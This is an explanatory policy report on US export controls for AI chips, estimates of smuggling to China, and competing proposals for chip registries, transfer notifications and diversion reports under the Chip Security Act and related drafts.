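# Mandatory Reporting of AI Chip Transfers, from First Sale to Destruction

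## Controlled AI chips and what governments learn when they change hands

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers, and Nvidia makes most of those. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly to keep them out of China. Several proposals would go further and require owners of restricted chips to tell a government when they sell, lease, move or destroy one. A related bill, the Chip Security Act, would require technical safeguards from manufacturers, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026).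 The value of a reporting duty depends first on what the government already learns without it.

Nvidia typically sells its chips to partner companies such as Supermicro, which assemble them into servers, usually with eight GPUs each. The servers go to AI laboratories and cloud companies, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. For a large order, the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate together. For sales further down the chain, Nvidia may never learn who the buyer is.

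### What the export rules cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sort sensitive goods by classification number. 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them. In October 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the performance limits in 3A090 into two paragraphs, .a and .b. It also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other classifications, for goods that are listed elsewhere but reach the same performance. For example, a server with encryption functions can fall under 5A992.z, so a reporting law that named only 3A090 and 4A090 would not cover it. The term "controlled chip" covers all of these goods.

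Chip performance is measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

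The EAR regulate three kinds of movement. An export takes an item out of the United States. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes a reexport as the movement of an item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end user or end use of an item within one foreign country. On a plain reading, this last definition does not depend on who owns the item or where in the country it is, so a company that moves its servers across town and uses them as before has made no transfer, and neither has an investor who buys the servers and leaves the existing user in place.

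### What BIS already receives

BIS learns the most from license applications, in which the applicant names the parties, the goods and the intended use. The number of applications depends on where BIS requires a license. Until November 2026, the requirement covered about 40 countries, plus companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that BIS was probably receiving very few applications for advanced AI chips, because a country-wide ban made applying pointless.

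Two changes in 2026 should raise the number. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An interim final rule, in force since November 19, extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning movement of a chip to a place or user that its authorization does not allow. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

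Governments also learn about chip transfers from export filings. A company that ships controlled chips from the United States files an electronic record listing the parties, classification, quantity, value, destination and any license number. The filing covers only that one border crossing. Servers that a manufacturer builds in Taiwan and sends straight to Malaysia never cross the US border, so nobody files, even where the foreign direct product rule (which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology) brings the shipment under US law.

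BIS can also attach conditions to a license, such as a report on delivery or a limit on resale, but these help only where a license exists. For shipments without one, the November rule created a new report. US-headquartered companies can receive chips in the five added countries without a license if someone files a report, but law firms differ on who must file it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the report to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a monthly duty on the recipients. The difference matters because an exporter knows what it shipped, but only the recipient knows where the servers are six months later. Under either reading, this is the closest thing in current law to a general transfer notification, and it applies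 to the group of buyers that BIS has chosen to trust.

Everything else stays in company files. The EAR require parties to keep records of their transactions for five years and to produce them on request. Under the November rule, exporters must also obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS sees these records only if it requests them, and it has to know whom to ask about. For example, Commerce Department investigators had to request Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips (Gioino, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*, 2026).

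### Where the trail stops

For most chips abroad, tracking stops after the first authorized delivery. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, reported by The Information, that shows how little effort smuggling then takes. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, so the broker also rented space in a Malaysian data center to fool the inspectors. The chips sat in the racks there for some weeks before the smugglers shipped them to China.

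On paper, the chips had gone to a Malaysian company at a Malaysian address. Nobody had to report on them to BIS after that, so a missing report could not alert the agency. BIS also had little capacity to check in person. Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They put the enforcement budget at about $55 million in 2024, less than they think smugglers earned from three reported cases.

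### How many chips go astray

Estimates of how many controlled chips are smuggled into China have risen steeply. CNAS (2023) guessed that the number that year would be in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The paper's smuggling estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times. The main pathway multiplies the number of vendors selling controlled chips in China (38 to 150) by each vendor's sales (17 to 1,000 chips a month). As a rough check, the geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year per vendor, which gives just under 120,000 chips a year. The simulation also includes, with 20 percent probability, a pathway in which small cloud companies serve as fronts and reexport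 40 to 99 percent of the chips they buy. The weak point is sales per vendor. The paper's tally of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips a year, but the model uses that figure as the bottom of its range because a few reported deals involved thousands of chips. If 200 were typical, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year. The paper concedes that it concentrated on ways smuggling could succeed.

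The newest estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from April. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, so that a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's computing capacity, and sets its result beside the CNAS figures and those of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
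|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI estimates the same flow at both ends. At the export end, it adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts them for error and scales them up for undiscovered cases. The resulting median is 530,000. At the Chinese end, it models the gray market much as CNAS did and arrives at 700,000.

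The overlap between the two results gives some reason to trust them, but less than it seems to. Nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion in servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The scaling factor is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each known chip represents four diverted chips if the rate is 25 percent, but ten if it is 10 percent. The ChinaTalk figure and half of Epoch AI's model also both build on the CNAS work, so the estimates in the table agree partly because they share a source.

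So the totals could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, but it is much harder to doubt that diversion happens on a large scale. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied it. Gioino reports that, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang accepted under oath in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

### An invented lot of 100 servers

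A hypothetical example helps show which transfers the present rules cover. A manufacturer in California sells 100 servers, each with eight H200 chips, to a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller leases 30 servers to a Malaysian cloud company, which installs them in its own data center. The reseller moves another 30 to a site it owns in Japan and sells 35 privately to a second Malaysian company. It keeps the last five, with 40 chips, until they wear out and then scraps them. All of this happens after November 19, 2026. None of the three companies in Malaysia has its headquarters or parent in the United States or an embargoed country, and no party is on a US blacklist.

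| Step | Term in the EAR | What someone must send to BIS or file |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment of 100 servers (800 chips) to Malaysia | Export | License application and export filing, plus any report that the license demands |
| Lease of 30 servers (240 chips) | In-country transfer | License application, unless the original license already covers the lessee |
| Move of 30 servers (240 chips) to Japan | Reexport | Nothing, unless a license condition requires it |
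| Private sale of 35 servers (280 chips) | In-country transfer | License application, unless the original license already covers the buyer |
| Scrapping of 5 servers (40 chips) | None | Nothing, unless a license condition requires it |

The two applications for moves within Malaysia describe only planned transfers. For the original export, BIS can compare the plan with the export filing, which includes the license number, but no such filing exists for a lease or sale inside Malaysia. BIS may therefore know that it approved the handover of 35 servers without knowing how many, if any, changed hands. A reseller that skips the application breaks the law, but leaves no gap in BIS's files for an official to notice. The buyer is not required to file its own report.

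The reseller could instead keep the 30 servers and rent out their computing power over the internet, without moving any chips. The November rule requires a license once a data center, or several linked ones, provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries, and switching to that use later also requires authorization. All 800 chips together score about 12.8 million TPP, just over the threshold. The 240 leased chips score about 3.8 million, so renting them to a Chinese company would stay well below it. However, Holland & Knight reports that BIS now interprets an older control as covering any data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power.

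The reseller doesn't have to report either the transfer to Japan or the scrapping. Japan is not among the destinations that require a license, so the reseller can lawfully move 240 chips there without telling anyone. If it destroys the 40 scrapped chips on its own premises, there is no new user or use to report, and BIS's records are the same whether the chips were shredded or passed to a broker.

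Before November 19, 2026, the files would have contained even less. A shipment to Malaysia between these companies needed no license, and neither did the lease or the private sale. The export filing would have been the only mandatory record in the lot's whole life, and there would have been none if the servers had shipped from a factory in Taiwan.

Malaysia's government may soon learn more than the US government does when AI chips change hands. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These disclosures could record servers when they arrive at a data center, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would receive them only if Malaysia shared them.

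## The proposals and how they differ

People use "chip tracking" for at least three different duties. A registry is a government's record of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. A transfer notification is a report that a chip has changed, or will change, owner, holder, place or condition. A diversion report is required only when there are signs that a chip has been diverted.

The distinction would have mattered in the case of the 2,400 H100s that a Malaysian shell company shipped to China. With a registry, BIS would have had a record of the chips at a particular Malaysian data center, and an inspector could have gone there and found the racks empty. With transfer notifications, BIS would have received a report when the shell company bought the chips, but the smugglers would almost certainly not have filed another when they shipped them on. With diversion reports alone, BIS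 would have heard nothing until an honest party noticed that the chips were gone and reported it.

In practice the duties overlap. A registry goes out of date unless owners report their transfers. Transfer notifications gradually form a partial registry, which omits every chip that has not been transferred since the duty began. Diversion reports never add up to a registry, because they cover only the chips that were diverted.

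### Registries

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents a detailed early design with a broader aim than export control. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody was training large AI models in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would examine the logs stored on a random sample of a company's chips. That works only if they know about all of the company's chips, so Shavit added a "chip-owner directory".

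The directory would start at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or less, so governments could plausibly count the output. They would then follow the silicon through cutting and packaging, and if any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique ID to that owner, who would have to update the entry if the chip was resold or damaged. Random inspections would check the entries, and the authorities could investigate any owner who claimed to have lost or destroyed a large number of chips. Shavit would have an international consortium of governments run the directory and would exempt individual buyers, as long as they held only a small share of the chips.

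The factory count is included because an inspector who samples from a list can discover that a listed chip is missing, but not that an unlisted chip exists. The count shows how many chips the list should contain. Shavit concedes that the weakness is chips sold before tracking begins. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

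CNAS published a registry proposal for export control in the same year. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the proposal called for mandatory reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning. Reporting possession helps with older chips, because owners must declare what they hold even if they never transfer it. Reporting decommissioning removes dead chips from the list. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also argues that a registry is hard to evade by spreading a training run over many small sites. This is less efficient than using one large cluster, so the developer needs, and must hide, more chips in total.

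Later proposals differ on who reports and what the record includes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have chip owners and data center operators report, with the owner and location updated at every sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have producers, sellers and resellers report. This covers the sales chain well, but when a company moves its own servers abroad, there is no seller to report the move. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add each chip's declared use to the record and have customs officers seize unregistered hardware.

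These papers give optimistic estimates of feasibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a government could have an ownership registry running in less than a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term. These estimates are believable for the database and the first sale, since so few companies make the chips. They are harder to believe for later resales, such as a third resale between two small companies abroad, where smuggling tends to happen.

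### Factory registration plus transfer reports

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives chip companies and owners separate duties. Companies would register their chips at manufacture, and owners would report later transfers. Cheng thought registration would be easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would need to deal with only two or three companies.

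Transfer reports were the harder half of the proposal. American companies already report transfers of some goods, such as defense articles, but Cheng found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a deal between themselves. The United States could try to impose this duty through the foreign direct product rule. A company that refused could lose access to American supply chains, including future chips. Cheng believed imposing the duty would require a "drastic expansion" of the rule and expected US allies to object to the surveillance.

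Cheng also predicted that the most likely route was an executive order telling BIS to set up a registry, because Congress was gridlocked, although BIS would probably need more money to enforce it. Cheng considered security features on the chips themselves unlikely, since they were difficult to build and users could probably bypass them. Bills in Congress have since taken nearly the reverse order, beginning with security features and leaving the registry to the Commerce Department's discretion.

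### A draft rule for transfer notifications

In 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed a leaner version of their earlier plan, which they believe BIS could run without a larger budget or new legal powers. Mitt Romney, then a senator, had mentioned a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024. The 2025 paper includes draft text for a new section of the EAR, modeled on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras.

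The duty would apply when more than 100 servers or other items classified under 4A090 change location or owner within three months and a foreign place or party is involved. The previous owner would email BIS a spreadsheet with a line for each item: its serial number, product name and classification, the new owner, whoever owns or operates the new location, and the dates the owner expects the transaction to begin and end. Another column would record whether the owner has declared the item lost.

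The draft covers some events that the EAR's existing categories leave out. A "location change" is any move from one address to another, even between two buildings of the same company. Moving servers across town would count, although it is not an in-country transfer under the EAR. An "ownership change" includes a sale to an investor who leaves the existing user in place, and it can include a merger. Leases and loans are not ownership changes, so a company that leased out its servers without moving them would have nothing to report, even though the lessee now controlled the chips.

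The draft rule would need changes before BIS could adopt it. The body of the paper gives companies a month to report, but the draft rule gives them until the end of the following month, so a transfer on July 1 could be reported as late as August 31. Two paragraphs refer only to "exports", so a reseller could argue that they don't cover a sale within Malaysia. The draft also omits destruction. If an owner shreds a server on its own premises, the server's owner and address don't change, so the owner wouldn't have to report it and BIS's database would still list the server.

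Grunewald and Fist are much less worried than Cheng about foreign companies. Their reporting duty applies to goods that are already subject to the EAR, so a reseller abroad that failed to report would violate rules that already apply to its chips. BIS could fine it, blacklist it and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it. The legal design seems right for chips that the foreign direct product rule already covers. But Cheng also had doubts about politics and enforcement, and Grunewald and Fist offer little evidence that a small distributor in a third country would comply.

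### The Chip Security Act in 2025

Congress has focused mostly on diversion reports. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill a week later. Both bills would require controlled chips to have location verification, a technical check of where a chip is, before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them abroad. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to put the requirement into effect.

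The bills also contain a reporting duty, with the same wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Anyone who has received a license or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer the chips must promptly report to BIS if they obtain "credible information" that a chip is somewhere other than the location in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to.

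The table below applies three of the designs to the invented lot of 100 servers from the previous section. It ignores the 100-item threshold in the Grunewald and Fist draft, which a lot of exactly 100 would not exceed.

| Step | Shavit's directory | Grunewald and Fist's draft rule | Senate bill of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment of 100 servers to Malaysia | New owner entered | Manufacturer reports | No report |
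| Lease of 30 servers, which move to the lessee's data center | No change, since the owner is the same | Reseller reports the new location | No report if a license covers the lessee |
| Move of 30 servers to Japan | No change, since the owner is the same | Reseller reports the new location | Manufacturer reports if it learns of the move |
| Private sale of 35 servers | New owner entered | Reseller reports | No report if a license covers the buyer |
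| Scrapping of 5 servers on site | Entry updated | No report | No report |

The entry for Japan in the last column is odd. The reseller may lawfully move the servers there without a license, but the manufacturer would have to report the move to BIS if it heard about it, because the servers would no longer be at the location in its license application. The Senate bill does not limit the reporting duty to illegal moves. But it also does not generally require license holders to look for diverted chips, so a manufacturer that never asks what happened to its servers will rarely have anything to report. The sponsors presumably expected location verification to supply the information.

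The duty also applies only to a person who has "received" an authorization. BIS did not require a license for most buyers in Malaysia when the Malaysian shell company bought its H100s, so it is at least debatable whether anyone in that chain would have received an authorization.

A U.S. House of Representatives draft of the bill from July 2025 kept the diversion report but extended the deadline for both duties from 180 days to one year. It also widened the choice of security mechanism, making location verification through software one option alongside regular on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies that all their chips were accounted for. In August, Huizenga drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the bill to that year's defense legislation. The attempt did not produce a law, and the bill was back before a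 House committee the following spring.

### From credible information to failed confirmation

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The bill seems to have met little opposition in committee. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* tracking page records a vote of 42 to 0 to advance it, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

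The committee's text replaced the diversion report with a requirement to tell BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the new clause at length. The Commerce Department would have to issue a rule "that includes a reporting requirement" within a year of enactment. The rule would allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, and it would also cover evidence of tampering.

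The 2025 bills require a report only when someone has evidence that a chip has been diverted, while the March text requires one when there is no evidence that the chip has stayed in place. Suppose the Malaysian shell company's chips had been responding to location checks until the smugglers unplugged them. Under the 2025 bills, the missing responses would hardly be "credible information" of diversion, since the chips might be broken or switched off, but the March text would require a report once the time for repairs had run out.

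This makes the March duty much stronger against smugglers who leave no paper trail, but it would probably also produce many more false alarms, because chips fail, companies switch servers off and networks go down. The repair period is meant to filter out these false alarms, but the clause that Rehman quotes does not say how long it should be or who must report. The 2025 bills named license holders, while the March text leaves the choice to the rule.

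The new duty is also narrower in that it covers only illegal diversion to a destination of concern. The 2025 bills also covered chips that stayed in the right country but went to the wrong user. If a Malaysian company secretly handed its servers to a Chinese company in the same data center, a location check would still show the chips in Malaysia, and the March text would require no report unless there was evidence of tampering.

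On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the measure to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. It repeats the reporting clause almost word for word, except that the final rule now "may include" the requirement. BIS already has reporting rules, such as the one for thermal imaging cameras, so the permission probably gives it little new power. But the Commerce Department would no longer have to require these reports.

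| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, or there is evidence of tampering | Same as March |
| Who reports | Holders of a license or other authorization | Left to the rule | Left to the rule |
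| Must BIS require reports? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for BIS to act | 180 days | One year | One year, if it chooses to |

The June amendment also softens the underlying requirement for security mechanisms. Under the March text, the Commerce Department had to require them "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, the department would first have to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, and the requirement would then apply only as far as consistent with the department's recommendations.

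Rehman assumes, without offering evidence, that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga acknowledged industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration. That makes some industry influence plausible, but it does not show which changes came from whom.

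Under the June amendment, a US-headquartered company can use a periodic attestation that all its chips are accounted for as its "chip security mechanism", provided that it keeps continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could thus submit a signed statement instead of using a technical check. This is close to the duty to report possession in the CNAS registry of 2023, except that the attestation does not have to list each chip.

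### The power to keep a record

Every version of the bill whose details are public would also allow a registry but not require one. The Senate bill would let the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. The July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment retain both powers, and Rehman describes the record in the March text as optional too.

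The bills differ more in who must supply the data. Under the 2025 version, the department could demand it only from people with a license or other authorization. The June 2026 amendment extends this to almost everyone who handles a chip that is going to, or changing hands in, a foreign country: those who design, make, sell, distribute, export, guard or oversee it, and those who transfer it under a license. This would cover Nvidia, server makers, resellers and probably companies that guard or run the data centers. A buyer who holds the chips without selling them, or guarding them for anyone else, is less clearly covered. The change matters most for resales, where the person who knows the new user may never have applied for a license.

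The power still falls short of a registry in Shavit's sense. The amendment does not say which events require an update, how soon the update is due or what happens to the entry when an owner destroys a chip. The department could settle these points by regulation, perhaps by adopting something like the Grunewald and Fist draft, or it could do nothing. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, both to help current enforcement and because it could later be used to verify an international treaty on AI, which was Shavit's purpose.

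The record would cover more types of hardware than the Grunewald and Fist rule, which applies only to 4A090 items. The Senate bill lists 3A090, 4A090, two of the related ".z" classifications and anything substantially similar. The June amendment covers the related ".z" classifications generally, so it would include a server with encryption functions under 5A992.z. It also directs the department to limit the definition to products designed or marketed for data centers.

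### Chips inside the United States

The bills concern chips abroad, and the June amendment makes this limit explicit. It does not direct the Commerce Department to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. This does not forbid the department from using other powers over domestic chips, but the Chip Security Act would not instruct it to do so.

The exclusion spares American data centers most of the burden and probably makes the bill easier to pass. But the record would begin when a chip leaves the country, or when a factory abroad ships it to a foreign buyer. If a front company bought servers in California and smuggled them out under a false label, there would be no earlier entry to show they were missing. Grunewald and Fist's rule would cover some of these cases, because it counts a sale to a foreign company even if the servers stay in the United States, but it would not cover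 a sale to a front company registered in the US.

Without records of domestic chips, BIS would also lose the check that Shavit built into the directory. If BIS subtracted the chips recorded abroad from Nvidia's total output, the remainder would include both the chips in the United States and any that had gone missing. BIS would have no separate count of the domestic chips, so it couldn't tell how many were missing.

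### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was still a proposal in November 2026. The stand-alone House bill had cleared committee, but The Lobby lists no vote on the House floor. The act's best chance of passing was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the stand-alone bill would cost the federal government $12 million through 2031.

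On November 18, Rehman reported that negotiators were still discussing the measure as part of that bill and that the final text was due in December. If they keep the March wording, BIS will have to require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. If they follow Huizenga's June amendment, the bill will authorize diversion reports and a registry but require neither.

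## Which events and how many chips trigger a report

A reporting rule must specify which events owners have to report, and the June 2026 amendment leaves this open. Most proposals also set a threshold, a quantity below which nobody has to report. There are seven main candidates for reportable events.

| Event | Definition | What BIS misses if the rule omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Ownership passes to another person or company, whether or not the chip moves | Every owner after the first |
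| Lease | The owner keeps title but gives someone else possession of the chip for a period | The company that actually has the chip |
| Relocation | The chip moves to another address, with the same owner and holder | Moves abroad within one company |
| Change of holder | Someone else takes possession without a sale or lease, for example as the new operator of the owner's servers | A new operator behind an unchanged owner |
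| Sale of the owning company | A buyer gains control of the company, which still owns the chip | Chips that someone acquires by buying a company |
| Loss or theft | The owner cannot account for the chip, or someone has taken it without permission | Any sign that the chip has left the owner's control |
| Destruction | The chip no longer works and nobody can repair it | Which chips on the list no longer exist |

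Several of these events can happen at once. If the reseller in the invented example sells 35 servers and trucks them to the buyer's data center, the chips get a new owner, address and holder on the same day. One report can cover all three changes, as long as any one of them is enough to require a report.

Sales are the easiest event to define. Grunewald and Fist include gifts and transfers between affiliated companies, so a seller can't avoid a report by calling a sale a gift or routing it through a subsidiary. Their draft leaves out leases and loans, which it treats as temporary. This is risky because AI chips age quickly, and a long lease can cover most of a chip's useful life. A five-year lease with an option to buy the server for a dollar is effectively a sale. A rule could instead count any lease longer than, say, 30 days. Renting computing power over the internet is a separate matter,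 because the customer never takes possession of a chip.

Relocation is the most important event to report for catching smuggling. A smuggler won't report a shipment to China, but if owners must report moves, an empty rack with no reported move is evidence of a violation. Without that duty, an owner whose servers are missing can tell an inspector that they are at another site, and may have broken no rule by moving them.

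Changes of holder are common because several companies often share the work of running a data center. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, control digital access to them and use the computing power. A rule that tracked only the chips' owner and address would miss a reseller that left its servers in place and handed the keys and passwords to another company. The definition of a holder would need to exclude freight companies and repair shops, or each truck journey could require two reports.

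Under the Grunewald and Fist draft, a merger or acquisition "may" count as an ownership change if a new entity gains control of the chips. Companies would need a firmer test, such as whether the buyer holds a majority of the votes. If the rule excluded these deals, a Chinese company could buy a Malaysian company instead of its servers, and BIS's record would still show the same owner at the same address.

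The draft's spreadsheet has a column for lost chips, but loss alone does not require a report. A theft arguably counts as a change of location, but the owner is unlikely to know the new address. The simplest solution is to require a report once the owner discovers that a chip is missing.

A rule that counts chips must also limit what owners can gain by declaring them lost or destroyed. Under BIS's 2025 framework, chips that owners had lost, damaged, relocated or resold no longer counted toward the limits on computing power for each country and for some approved companies. A company at its limit could therefore have made room for new chips by declaring old ones lost or damaged, so the evidence for such claims matters. An unplugged chip, or one sold for parts, may still work and should not count as destroyed.

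### Chips, boards or servers

Grunewald and Fist's threshold of "more than 100 items" in three months doesn't specify whether an item is a server or a circuit board inside it, since 4A090 covers both. A server sold as one unit would most naturally count as one item.

| Step | Servers | Chips | Approximate TPP | More than 100 servers? | More than 100 chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment to Malaysia | 100 | 800 | 12.8 million | No | Yes |
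| Lease | 30 | 240 | 3.8 million | No | Yes |
| Move to Japan | 30 | 240 | 3.8 million | No | Yes |
| Private sale | 35 | 280 | 4.5 million | No | Yes |
| Scrapping | 5 | 40 | 0.6 million | No | No |

The manufacturer has nothing to report because it ships exactly 100 servers and the threshold is more than 100. The reseller has nothing to report either, even if it makes the lease, the move and the sale within the same three months, because they add up to 95 servers. The lot is worth $40 million at the price the Chinese buyer paid in the Malaysian shell company case, about $50,000 per chip, and BIS would receive no notification of any of it. If the rule counted chips instead of servers, only the scrapping would fall below the threshold.

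Counting servers also treats similar goods differently. A dealer who sells 101 cards with one GPU each passes the threshold with 101 chips, while the manufacturer stays under it with 800. The black market includes cards as well as servers. Grunewald and Fist found 75 listings for restricted cards and 57 for servers on three Chinese online marketplaces, although some were probably fake. They also found Chinese-built servers for sale that contained restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests that smugglers bring in loose cards or modules and assemble the servers in China. A rule could cover all of these by counting every controlled chip, whether it is loose, on a card or in a server.

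### Computing performance and money

Another option is to count total computing performance. A threshold of 1.6 million TPP would equal about 100 H200s, but only 50 chips that were twice as fast, so the threshold would not need updating for each chip generation. The EAR already use this measure, and in January 2026 BIS limited its more lenient policy on sales to China to chips below 21,000 TPP. However, TPP does not capture everything that makes a chip useful. In its 2025 framework, BIS told reviewers of some exports to also check memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write data.

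Performance thresholds can also be far too high to help against smuggling. In 2024, BIS proposed reporting rules for large AI developers and computing clusters under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended a registry of US clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the threshold in the order. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so reaching that threshold takes about 50,000 H100s. The institute calculated that such a cluster could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 11 days, and suggested that 10¹⁹ might be a better threshold. Even that is about 5,000 H100s, more than twice the Malaysian shell company's order. A threshold of this size can identify a company able to train a very large model, but not a broker who supplies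 such a company a few racks at a time.

The institute also wanted chipmakers to report "large purchases" and owners to report sales of a "significant number" of chips. It did not define either term, so companies would have had to guess which transactions to report.

Price is a worse basis for the reporting threshold, even though sellers already have invoices. Prices change with supply, affiliated companies can set any price they like when they sell to each other, and a relocation has no price. A chip's price also falls as it ages while its performance stays the same, so if the price halves, twice as many chips can be transferred without a report.

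### Splitting an order

A buyer can avoid any threshold that applies to single shipments by splitting a purchase into smaller orders. The Malaysian shell company's 2,400 H100s would fill 300 servers, which could be sent in three shipments of exactly 100. Grunewald and Fist address this by adding up transfers over any three-month period, so three such shipments in one month would count as 300 servers.

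A seller could still transfer 100 servers every three months without reporting, or 3,200 chips a year. Many smugglers would not need to slow down to avoid reporting. In the paper's smuggling model, the midpoint for sales by a vendor in China is about 130 chips a month, or roughly 49 servers every three months. These vendors may buy from several sources, so we can't infer the size of each transfer abroad from their sales. But a threshold of 100 servers would probably catch the largest deals and miss much of the ordinary smuggling trade.

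The draft also doesn't specify whose transfers to add together. It makes the previous owner responsible for the report, so presumably each owner adds up its own transfers. A buyer could then get 60 servers from each of five sellers, and no seller would have to report. Adding up each buyer's purchases would solve this, but a seller can't see what the buyer has bought elsewhere. BIS could calculate the total only if it received reports of the smaller transfers, which the threshold exempts.

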